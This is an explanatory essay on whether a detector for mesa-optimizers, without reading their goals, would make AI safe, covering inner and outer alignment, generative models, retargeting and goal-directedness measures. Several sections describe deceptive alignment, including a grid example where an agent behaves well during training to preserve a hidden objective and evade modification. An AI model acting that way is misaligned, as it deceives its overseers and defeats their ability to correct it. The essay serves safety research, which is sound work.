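# Would Reliable Detection of Mesa-Optimizers Be Enough to Make an AI Safe? The General Case and the Case of Generative Models

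## The question and the concepts behind it

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that itself runs a search, comparing possible outputs or plans and selecting those that score well on some objective. Training produces this objective, which can differ from the one the developers trained the model on. Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable model could then pursue something its developers never chose. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might one day produce a tool that reliably detects whether a model is a mesa-optimizer. Would such a tool be enough to make an AI safe if it answered only yes or no, without revealing the objective? Does the answer change if the model only predicts text, or simulates the world that the text describes?

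A small example shows what such a tool would have to distinguish. Developers train a network to output a path through one long, complicated maze. The network can succeed either by storing the list of turns or by running a general search procedure for finding paths. Both versions output the same path, so no test on that maze can tell them apart. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who coined the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used this case to argue that training on a single maze could still favour the searching version. If the maze is long enough, the list of turns takes more information to write down than the search procedure does, and training tends to produce compact solutions.

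Whether a network searches is a separate question from what it searches for. In another maze from the same paper, every door in training happens to be red. The developers reward the network with 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. A network with the objective of reaching anything red would earn the same reward as one with the objective of reaching doors. The two objectives lead to different places only when the doors turn blue and red objects that are not doors appear. A yes-or-no detector would flag both networks but could not show which one was heading for the doors.

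### Optimizers inside trained models

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on what the system computes, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, since training has optimized them to make few errors but they do not optimize anything themselves. TreeQN, a game-playing agent, is an optimizer because it estimates the value of an action by searching a tree of possible future states. Its designers built that search in, but a sufficiently flexible network could in principle learn something similar. Other definitions of an optimizer exist, and Hubinger and colleagues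 concede that nobody has a general and precise one.

Training is a search through the possible settings of a network's parameters. The learning algorithm that runs this search, usually a form of gradient descent, is the *base optimizer*, and the loss or reward it uses to select parameters is the *base objective*. If the search finds a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to select its outputs is its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent that has formed somewhere inside it. This distinction becomes important for models that simulate people.

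Training will not always produce such a network. Simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, so a network that plays it gains nothing from search. The 2019 paper gives a rough model of when search pays. Let a task consist of *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a network that can do *x* bits of searching at run time costs *f(x)*. The base optimizer must spread whatever remains over all *N* situations, while the network can apply its own *x* bits in full to whichever situation it meets. Each situation therefore receives

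$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. If *f* grows ever more steeply, this sum is largest where the next bit of run-time search would cost *N* bits of training effort (provided that *P* covers the bill). With two kinds of situation, search must be cheap to be worth building. With a million, almost any affordable price is worth paying. The paper presents this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, but the direction is clear enough: the more varied the work, the stronger the pull towards mesa-optimizers.

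The paper draws most of its cases from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, but its argument does not depend on that setting. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists next-word prediction, the task on which developers first train language models, as another setting where a mesa-optimizer can arise.

### Inner, outer and deceptive alignment

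The *outer alignment* problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intentions and the base objective, and the *inner alignment* problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Either gap can lead a model to do something other than what people want. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, stressed the distinction underlying both terms, between the loss function that developers use for training and the objective that the model learns to follow internally.

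Biological evolution is the standard analogy. It selected organisms for leaving offspring and so produced human brains, which plan and choose by their own objectives, such as pleasure, love and curiosity. In the environment where humans evolved, those objectives led to offspring often enough. Now people use contraception, and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out, a taste for sweet food that once helped them find scarce nutrition makes them overweight. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison only as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen.

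A mesa-optimizer whose objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere is *pseudo-aligned*. The network that heads for red things is an example. Researchers have since built mazes that can produce this kind of error, such as Cheese in the Corner, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes. In this maze, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. If the cheese always lies near the same corner in training, a network can learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. The mouse's path to an empty corner does not show whether the network is a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective. The network may have planned a route there, or it may only have learned a habit of moving in that direction.

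Even when a network is certainly searching, its behaviour can also fail to reveal its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always lights a lamp ten seconds later, with no other way to light it. A mesa-optimizer that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press as often as they can. An observer can tell them apart only by changing the environment or examining the network's internals.

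*Deceptive alignment* is the case in which looking at behaviour helps least. A model whose objective differs from the intended one behaves well during training because doing so serves its own objective later. The 2019 paper gives an example in which training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a three-by-three grid, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. Training can alter the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its objective with the intended one, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows the set-up will therefore behave perfectly for as long as training lasts.

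The example assumes that the agent knows a good deal, and Hubinger and colleagues list three general conditions for deceptive alignment. First, the model's objective must extend beyond the next parameter update, or the model has no reason to protect it. Second, the model must have some understanding that training selects it by a base objective, and of what that objective is. Third, the model must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training stops or because of something the model does. Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative and did not claim that these conditions were likely to hold. If the conditions do hold, a flawless training record is no evidence of a good objective, which is the main reason to want a detector that examines the network's internals.

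### Generative models, conditioning and simulacra

The second half of the question concerns models that developers do not train to pursue a goal. A *generative model* learns to reproduce the distribution of its data. The usual example is a language model trained to predict text. A person gives it the beginning of a text, and it produces a probable continuation. In this process, called *conditioning*, the prompt narrows everything the model could generate to what is likely to follow the prompt.

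*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Jozdien, illustrates the idea with a prompt that describes an asteroid about to hit the Earth and then introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the impact. A strong model would continue with the broadcast such a world would probably produce, including whatever had changed in society by then. An optimizer told to obtain many paperclips looks for the plan that yields the most, whereas a generative model conditioned on somebody wanting many paperclips describes what that person would probably do, which in Jozdien's example is to go to a shop and buy a lot of them. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that one can understand large language models as predictors of this kind and that careful conditioning could make them both powerful and safe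 to use, though they also warn of potentially fatal problems.

The characters and processes that a model represents and continues are its *simulacra*. One example is Alice, from a question that Evan Hubinger posed and Adam Jermyn took up in his post *Conditioning Generative Models*. A prompt describes Alice, the language model simulates her, and everything she writes looks aligned. Hubinger asked whether other prompts could reveal if she is deceptive. Alice may have goals and make plans even if the model has none and is only estimating what somebody like her would write next. A conclusion about the model therefore may not apply to Alice.

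Outer and inner alignment also mean something different for a generative model. Outer alignment is about whether good predictions lead to good outcomes. This depends on whether the training text represents the world well enough, and whether a careful prompt can get something trustworthy from the world the model has learned to predict. A hidden optimizer that merely behaves like a predictor is an inner alignment problem, and is only one of four problems that Jozdien distinguishes.

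### Where the question arose

The idea of avoiding mesa-optimizers instead of aligning them is as old as the term. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in their conclusion that if mesa-optimizers arise by default but can be prevented, it might be better to build systems without them than to solve inner alignment. Parts of outer alignment might also become unnecessary, since a system that does not optimize may not push a slightly wrong objective to a harmful extreme.

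Developers could put this idea into practice with the *detection-only rule*, under which they use a model only if a detector finds no mesa-optimizer in it. In 2022, Evan R. Murphy described several best-case outcomes for interpretability research, one of which paired reliable detection with precise *goal read-offs*, the ability to state from a model's internals exactly what its mesa-objective is. Developers with both abilities could keep a mesa-optimizer that had the right objective, whereas those with detection alone would have to reject it.

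In a post, Jozdien looked for a property of a model's inner workings that would rule out deceptive optimizers for as long as it held. One candidate was "non-agency", but the post left open what that property would look like in a network, or how training could encourage it. Murphy raised the weaker tool in a comment, replying that if interpretability advanced far enough to detect mesa-optimizers reliably, that ["might suffice for this"](). Jozdien agreed "almost entirely" and explained that the post was about the earlier step of working out what detecting a mesa-optimizer would involve mechanistically.

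The word "this" in Murphy's reply refers to checking a generative model for non-agency, not to solving alignment. Jozdien had provisionally defined agency as the ability to optimize at all, which makes his claim nearly true by definition, because a tool that reliably finds optimizers can also reliably show that there are none. Murphy's next remark went further. He wrote in the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* that he had previously thought detection and goal read-offs together could solve alignment, but had not considered that detection alone might be enough, because he had not been thinking of generative models. This larger claim needs its own argument, since it holds only if a generative model without a mesa-optimizer is also safe to use and worth using.

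### What would count as enough

Judging whether detection is "enough" requires a standard, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) supplies a usable one by evaluating every proposal on four components. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that really did optimize the loss or reward it was trained on. Inner alignment is whether training can guarantee a model that actually tries to achieve that objective. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do.

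The detection-only rule bears most directly on inner alignment, but it sidesteps that problem more than it solves it, because a model that is not an optimizer has no mesa-objective that could differ from the base objective. Hubinger includes the two tests of competitiveness for safety reasons rather than commercial ones. Doing nothing would never directly cause a catastrophe, but it also wouldn't reduce the danger from systems that others go on to build. A detector that rejected every capable model would leave its users in the same position.

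## What detection without knowledge of the goal can achieve

Under the detection-only rule, developers deploy a model if their detector finds no mesa-optimizer in it. For this to be safe, the detector must not have missed a dangerous mesa-optimizer (*reliability*), and the model must not become an optimizer, or part of one, after the check (*persistence*). Every failure the developers want to prevent must also require a mesa-optimizer (*coverage*). If these three premises hold, no deployed model will cause such a failure. But they could hold even if no model ever passed the check, so the argument also requires that developers can train useful models that pass, and can do so at a bearable cost (*availability*).

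The argument fails if any of these premises is false. If reliability fails, the model may already be a mesa-optimizer. If persistence fails, it may become one later. If coverage fails, it can do the damage without ever being a mesa-optimizer. If availability fails, the developers have a safe policy but no model to use. A single dangerous exception is enough to refute reliability, persistence or coverage. Availability is easier to satisfy, since it requires only one suitable model for each job that people want done.

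Real detectors would make errors, but assuming a perfect one shows most clearly how much a yes-or-no answer is worth.

### What reading the goal would add

Murphy called the pairing of detection with goal read-offs Scenario 2, which has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the tools show whether an AI is a goal-directed agent and, if it is, what its final goal is. Murphy took his notion of an agent from Alex Flint, who defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards some set of target states and keeps doing so when something pushes it off course. If the AI is not an agent of this kind, the weak tools cannot show whether it optimizes in some other way or not at all. The strong tools can show this, as well as the AI's intermediate goals and, if the AI runs on a collection of heuristics (learned rules of thumb), what those heuristics are.

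If developers can read a model's goal from its internals, they can compare it with the goal they trained the model for. This comparison would expose a deceptively aligned model however well it had behaved.

However, a read-off does not help developers produce a model with the right goal. Murphy warned that they could keep training and discarding models without any passing. If a share *p* of independent training runs passes, developers need 1/*p* runs on average to get one usable model, so a pass rate of one in twenty means an average of twenty full runs. If the task favours the wrong kind of model, *p* may be close to zero.

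Detection alone makes this loop worse, because developers must also reject optimizers with good goals and they learn less from each failure. Developers who discover that a network from the red-door maze has the goal "reach anything red" know to repaint some of the doors before the next run, but if they know only that the network performs a search, they cannot tell whether its goal was wrong.

A read-off may, however, miss one kind of case that the cruder rule would catch. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *suboptimality aligned* if its objective is wrong but some flaw in its reasoning makes it behave well. They imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans the room because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning. A precise read-off would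 expose this robot, since nobody wants a machine with that objective.

Murphy described a harder case, in which the AI has the intended goal but holds it only because of a mistake or a gap in its knowledge. After deployment it discovers the mistake and changes its goal, perhaps with catastrophic results. If the developers read off its goal before deployment, they would find exactly the one they had hoped for. In the strong version of the scenario, where they can also see the AI's intermediate goals, they could check whether it was being honest and then question it about its beliefs, but Murphy did not think this would guarantee safety. The detection-only rule excludes both AIs because they are optimizers, and the models it allows have no mesa-objective to change later. But the rule also excludes any useful models that are optimizers, and it is more limiting the more of them there are.

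### Would any useful model pass?

Murphy thought there was good reason to expect competitive advanced AIs to be mesa-optimizers. In his scenarios, he briefly considered something close to the detection-only rule as a backup for a lie detector that an AI might evade. He wrote that forbidding the AI to be an optimizer would rule out deceptive alignment, but might also make the AI less capable than its competitors.

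Games provide part of the case for this expectation. The best algorithms for chess, Go and shogi that Hubinger and colleagues knew of in 2019 used learned heuristics to guide a tree search that their designers had built in. A network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Such games are an extreme case of the varied work that favours searching at run time. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that having to predict people could encourage mesa-optimizers. People often plan, and a system that can reason about their planning may be able to reuse the same machinery to make its own plans.

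Murphy also cited an argument by Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, about how much data deep learning needs. Shah argued that developers could not reach human performance by training a separate network for every task, because each network would have to learn from scratch how the world works. If deep learning does produce an AI with general human-level abilities, he reasoned, it will do so by creating a new optimizing system that can take on the many tasks itself. He used Flint's definition, under which he said "search" and "mesa-objective" are less natural notions. His conclusion therefore fits the weak version of Scenario 2, which uses the same definition, better than it fits a detector for explicit search. Such a detector might fail to flag a system that reasons well but has no objective written down inside it.

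In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen argues more directly against availability, though he once held the opposite view. He had reasoned that language models were useful even though they did not seem to contain goal-directed algorithms, so people could benefit from them without risking misaligned goals. He still considers this mostly right for those models, but writes that he was wrong to extend it to useful superhuman abilities. To succeed despite obstacles that nobody foresaw, a system must have some model of why an action leads to an outcome, and it must choose the action because of that outcome. The absence of goals in weaker models is therefore not evidence about a system that we assume has such abilities. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training* draws a similar conclusion for AIs that could dramatically speed up new science on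 the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Such work involves many new and varied obstacles, and the report argues that AIs capable of it will probably pursue goals that nobody wanted.

If these arguments are right, every useful model would be an optimizer, so the detector would flag them all and could not help anyone choose between them. The good models would differ from the bad ones only in their goals, which the detector does not identify.

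Shah has given different answers on whether this will happen. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a chance of about 70% that human-level AI would be a mesa-optimizer if it arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques. In 2022, commenting on John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he said that the systems people care about would probably not contain a general search process that could take any goal. He saw the opposite view as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He also thought search was inefficient, because a model that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations cannot compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but whatever proposed those plans would then have done most of the work of finding a good one. The two answers may conflict less than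 they seem to, since Shah used "mesa-optimizer" more loosely than Hubinger and colleagues do.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the long-maze argument that training favours search because search is compact. According to the post, this argument works only if computation is unlimited. When computation is fixed, a network that searches uses computation and memory that could have run a better policy, and gradient descent does not favour short programs strongly enough to make up for this. Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that developers of many current models use far more computation to train them than to run them, which favours a network of finely tuned heuristics.

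This helps the detection-only rule less than it may seem. A model that compares ten plans and picks the best is still searching, so a strict detector would flag it even if it relied almost entirely on heuristics. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* also limits its conclusion to search and allows that training could favour other features of optimization, such as goal-directed behaviour. A goal-directed model that doesn't search would pass a detector for search, but its goal could still be bad.

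Developers could also try to make models that pass the detector more common. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping each system's task narrow and combining many specialized AI services instead of building one general system. They also suggest penalizing models for the time they take to compute an answer, which should favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance. They warn that this penalty could give any mesa-optimizer that still appears a convenient proxy for the intended objective. A perfect detector would remove that drawback, since developers would reject the mesa-optimizer anyway. Finding a model that passes therefore looks plausible for routine work. It is most doubtful for open-ended research, where nobody can list the obstacles in advance.

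### Harms that need no mesa-optimizer

Developers might reward a cleaning robot for how clean the floor looks to a camera. Sweeping dirt under the carpet scores well, so training turns it into a fixed habit. The finished robot compares no plans and has no mesa-objective, so the detector does not flag it. It behaves badly because it does what a bad training objective rewarded. All the searching took place during training, so a detector that examines the finished network will not find it.

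A good training objective does not guarantee good behaviour either. *Malign generalization without internal search* argues that an agent's abilities can carry over to new situations while its objective does not, even if the agent only switches between learned heuristics. In the post's example, an agent learns to land a spacecraft on pads that are always red, so it may choose which thrusters to fire based on where the red ground is. If a later landing site has a grey pad and a patch of red rock, the agent may fly skilfully to the rock. From the outside, this is the same failure as that of the maze network that heads for anything red, but the agent does not search internally for red things. Murphy recognized this limitation in Scenario 2, where he wrote that if an AI turns out to run on heuristics, the weak version of mesa-optimizer detection probably won't help its developers much.

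A detector for search also does not cover misuse, in which a person supplies the harmful objective, for example by asking a model for help with an attack. The model needs the relevant knowledge but does not need a goal of its own. Other detectors might catch some of what a detector for search misses. *Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes watching a language model for signs that it is simulating an agent with undesirable traits. Such an agent can be harmful even if the model itself is not an optimizer. A warning for "supervillainy" would be harmless while the model wrote a superhero comic, but if it appeared during the planning of a disarmament conference, the user would discard the text and start again. The scheme could tolerate many false alarms as long as it missed very little. It needs tools that recognize particular traits, which would give a developer more information than whether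 a model optimizes.

A defender of coverage can reply that these harms are limited, because a lander that flies to the wrong rock will not plan its way around the people who try to stop it. Wentworth similarly writes that a system without a general search process may not be very dangerous, if dangerous intelligence does require such a process. Hubinger and colleagues, whose main concern is a system that optimizes for a coherent but unsafe objective, are more cautious. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient for this. Coverage therefore fails for ordinary harms, and for catastrophes it depends on the assumption, which nobody has established, that only systems that search can cause them.

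The reasons for believing in coverage are also reasons to doubt availability, and vice versa. If large collections of heuristics can do whatever search can do, useful models will pass the detector, but nobody can assume they are harmless. If only search can overcome unforeseen obstacles, models without it are less dangerous but will also be bad at the research that people most want from advanced AI. The detection-only rule works best between these extremes, for valuable work that does not require a system to find its own way around new obstacles.

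Changing the definition of an optimizer does not remove the difficulty. A detector for anything goal-directed in Flint's sense would catch more dangerous heuristics but also reject more useful models, while a detector for explicit search alone would pass more of both.

### After the check

A model can pass a test for mesa-optimizers and later become part of a system that optimizes. *Malign generalization without internal search* includes a discussion of ants that shows how. Ants in a colony search collectively, whether or not any single ant searches, so someone who checked them one at a time might find no optimizer. The collective search can go badly wrong when the ants enter a "death spiral", which would be hard to predict from the basic pattern of their behaviour.

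An objection to Shah's argument about deep learning used an AI example of this kind. A large model learns to predict real-world data, and a second program turns a person's task into questions for the model. Together they could be an optimizing system even if neither is one alone. Shah agreed that his claim was about the whole system.

Memory can have a similar effect within a single model. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute, and that this makes mesa-optimization more likely. A search too long for one step could then run over many steps. Developers who follow the detection-only rule would therefore have to check the whole system rather than the model alone, including its memory and any connected programs, and check it again after each change. A perfect detector makes this possible.

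### Retargeting the search

If capable models turn out to be optimizers, developers might replace a model's goal instead of rejecting the model. Wentworth proposed this in 2022 under the name "Just Retarget the Search". His plan assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something people would like it to aim for, such as human values or what the user intends, and that it has developed a general search process that can take different targets. The first assumption is a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. Developers would find the concept and the search process, then set the concept as the new target.

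Under this plan, the developers do not need to understand the old goal, because they overwrite it. But besides knowing that the model is an optimizer, they must know where the search takes place and where it gets its target, and they must be able to express the new target in the form the AI uses internally. *Searching for Search* explains why even the location of the search could be hard to find. Researchers have clear examples of search algorithms, but the full range of them seems much larger and more flexible than those examples suggest.

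Wentworth claimed that retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem, since people would set the internal target directly. He accepted that outer alignment would remain unsolved, because somebody would still have to choose the right target. He did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly as it formed during training, so that they never had a misaligned AI.

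Much of the debate in the comments on Wentworth's post was about whether a search process can be separated from its goal. Shah gave the example of A*, a path-finding algorithm that decides which route to explore next by estimating how far each one still is from the goal. This estimate is a heuristic, and a good one can depend heavily on the goal. Developers who changed the goal would have to change the heuristic too, and Shah did not see how they would do that. Wentworth answered that a general searcher can produce its own heuristics by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance as an estimate, and this works for any two points.

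Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole AI is a single search for one fixed goal, and he expected training to fill it with shortcuts that serve only that goal. In the second, the AI sets itself subgoals and calls a general search routine to pursue each of them. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind, with a search that also calls itself to solve smaller problems, and developers would retarget only the outermost call. Shah found this design plausible and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. However, he expected further problems and still thought that real systems would be tuned more closely to what they were trained on.

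He also said that an AI of the second design was not a mesa-optimizer as he understood the term, and asked what its mesa-objective would be. His question matters for detection too, because the search routine gets a new objective with every call. A detector could correctly identify a search, while reading off the objective gave a different result each time.

Wentworth thought people already show that retargeting is possible. For example, within a couple of years, a colleague of his had to find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and write public explanations of grant decisions. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth believed that retargeting would basically work, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal person because it would single-mindedly pursue its target.

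Another commenter objected that retargeted systems could not compete, and gave the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Stockfish combines search with heuristics specialized for winning. If its developers retargeted it to maximize the number of pawns it ever had on the board, those heuristics would be useless, and the developers would have to recompute its endgame table. An AI retargeted at human values might be at a similar disadvantage against rivals that kept the goals their heuristics were specialized for. One reply was that such specialized AIs would not be general enough to pose most of the risk. Another was that developers with tools this good could probably retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough.

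Shah's other main objection was that retargeting depends on very good interpretability. In *debate*, where AIs argue against each other before a judge, even a crude tool could help, for example by showing that one debater was thinking about how to make pathogens. But developers who can only partly locate a search cannot retarget it. Murphy suggested a fallback for those who can find the search and read its target. They could restart training with different settings and inspect the new search as soon as it formed, so they might not need a full run each time. This would require reading the goal, which retargeting was meant to make unnecessary.

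The mesa-optimizer argument thus has opposite consequences for the two approaches. Retargeting needs a mesa-optimizer to work on, whereas the detection-only rule needs useful models that are not mesa-optimizers. A developer with the tools for both could use the models that pass and try to retarget the others. With a yes-or-no detector alone, the possible outcomes are these:

| Is the model a mesa-optimizer? | Is its goal good? | What the detection-only rule does | What is lost |
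|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rejects the model | A useful model with the right goal, and the cost of training it |
| Yes | Yes, but only because of a mistake it may later correct | Rejects the model | A model that might have worked well until it changed its goal |
| Yes | No | Rejects the model | The cost of training, with no clue about how to correct the goal |
| No | It has no mesa-objective, and its behaviour is good | Accepts the model | Nothing, as long as the model does not later become an optimizer or part of one |
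| No | It has no mesa-objective, but its training objective, its heuristics or its user's aims are bad | Accepts the model | Protection against the harm that follows |

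## What a detector would have to find inside a network

According to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, it is hard to tell whether a model is a mesa-optimizer partly because nobody has a general definition of an optimizer. Even with interpretability tools that let them follow every computation in a network, developers would still have to decide which ones count as optimizing.

The existing definitions disagree even about simple cases. Four such cases are a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room gets cold, a chess engine that searches through possible moves, a lookup table that lists the engine's move for every chess position (no real table could be that large), and a network that plays chess by thousands of learned rules of thumb without ever comparing two moves. Since a mesa-optimizer is by definition a trained model, we assume that training produced all four.

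### Searching and steering

Hubinger and colleagues count only the chess engine as an optimizer, because the lookup table plays the same moves without running a search of its own. Such a definition suits a detector that examines a network's internals. However, search is a matter of degree. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one, so a yes-or-no detector would need a cut-off.

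Some systems steer effectively without searching. *Selection vs Control*, which the alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote in response to the work on mesa-optimizers, distinguishes two things that people call optimization. A *selection* process can try an option, score it and move on to another, and only its final choice matters. A *control* process gets a single run in which every step counts. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has to turn sensor readings into steering and cannot go back to try a different path. The thermostat is also a controller. The chess engine combines the two, since it has one game to win and chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones. Demski pointed out that a guided missile might keep a simple model of where its target is heading and steer by a formula based on that model. It would then have no goal in the mesa-optimizer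 sense, even though it reasons about how to reach an objective.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski calls trained models that search *mesa-searchers*. His wider term, *mesa-controllers*, covers any trained model that effectively steers towards an objective, whether it searches, follows thermostat-like rules or relies on memory. All four cases above could qualify. He argues that two equally effective systems are equally worrying, whatever algorithm they run. He also sees no obvious place to draw a line between search and other methods, since there are many intermediate cases between brute-force search and a lookup table: searches guided by heuristics, methods such as binary search that still go through possibilities one by one, methods such as calculus that find the answer directly, and decision trees.

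Richard Ngo pointed out that the wider term, mesa-control, covers any highly competent policy. In response, Demski excluded totally *myopic* policies, roughly those that aim at nothing beyond the answer they are giving, though he had not settled on an exact definition. A myopic question-answering model may give bad answers, but it does not systematically push the world in any direction. Even with this exception, a detector for mesa-control would probably reject most of the capable models people want to use.

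Demski also considered a narrower criterion that might be more practical, which is whether a model represents its objective explicitly, separately from its knowledge of the world. Such a model can combine the two by direct calculation instead of search. It could still become deceptive, because training can raise its score by adding to its knowledge without changing its goal. A model with no explicit objective might learn bad habits, but there is little reason to expect them to serve the same end. A detector using this criterion would flag the engine but not the lookup table. It would also flag an ordinary thermostat, which stores its target temperature as a number.

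Alex Flint's definition, which Murphy borrowed, does not depend on a system's internal algorithm. In *The ground of optimization*, an optimizing system must recover from disturbances and head for its target states from anywhere in a *basin of attraction* much larger than the set of targets. The thermostat counts only together with the heater and the room. If somebody opens a window, the temperature drops and then recovers. The chess engine, the board and the opponent also form an optimizing system if the game tends towards a win for the engine whatever the opponent plays. They would still form one if the full lookup table replaced the engine. But a table that covered only the positions of ordinary games would have no reply once somebody moved a piece to an odd square. Disturbing a system can therefore distinguish the engine from an incomplete copy, but not from a perfect one.

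Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from an estimate *x*, measures the error as (*x*² − 2)², and repeatedly changes *x* a little in the direction that reduces the error. If somebody overwrites *x* with another positive number halfway through, the program will still arrive at 1.414. A network that only computed square roots this way would be an optimizing system in Flint's sense and, on a strict reading, an optimizer in Hubinger's, but it would probably be harmless. Flint's definition also covers growing trees and a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, but not the bottle cap, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

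In Flint's account, optimization comes in degrees. Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the valley floor makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system *retargetable*, because flipping a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. No microscopic change to the ball and the valley alone would do that. Retargetability is closer to what a safety detector should look for, since it suggests that the system stores a goal somewhere, but testing for it requires access to the system's internals.

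Flint warns that people cannot generally say which part of an optimizing system does the optimizing. A person needs a liver to earn money, but he argues that it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. This is another reason for developers to check the whole system rather than the model alone.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Behavioural measures give a score instead of a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose one called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For a policy *π* and a utility function *U*, which assigns a value to each outcome, the measure is

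$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the policy's decisions *D*. Pa<sub>*D*</sub> are the variables that directly influence a decision, such as what the system observes, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The set Π<sub>*U*</sub> contains the most random policy for each achievable level of expected utility, so the set includes policies that pursue the goal badly as well as ones that pursue it perfectly. MEG measures how much better we can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues *U* with some degree of competence than by guessing at random.

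The paper works this out for a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The most random policy for each level of utility moves towards the cheese with probability

$$q=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where *β* measures how strongly the goal guides the choice. At *β* = 0 the mouse is tossing a coin, and as *β* grows, *q* approaches 1. Suppose the real mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction then has *q* = 0.8, which requires *β* = ln 2, and its average log-probability is

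$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$$

Random guessing gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away, because the position of the cheese predicts both mice's movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for policies that do worse than chance would distinguish the mouse that runs away from the one that goes to the cheese.

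Doubling the utilities does not change the score, but adding decisions can change it. Ten two-way choices allow a maximum score of ten times ln 2, because more choices give more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. A developer therefore could not use one threshold for tasks of very different sizes.

The formula depends only on the policy's behavior, so the chess engine and the lookup table get the same score. A low score doesn't guarantee safety, because during training a deceptively aligned model takes the actions that the intended objective predicts. It would therefore score high for that objective and could score low for its own.

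Developers must also choose which goals to test for. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to a class of utility functions, for cases such as a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing users' preferences in an unknown way. The class has to be limited, because any system can be described as optimizing something. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a brick arguably has a *behavioural objective*, the objective that it appears to optimize. The brick's objective might be a function that equals 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. If the class contained functions like that one, every system that always responds to a situation in the same way would get the maximum score.

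Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so nothing it does can bring it closer to any. The mouse then scores zero on MEG, a measure of goal-directedness, whether it is searching desperately or wandering about. This is a problem for a safety test, because a model whose goal is out of reach in the test environment also scores zero for that goal. They describe a partial remedy from Everitt and colleagues, who estimate a system's capabilities and then measure how willingly it uses them for a task.

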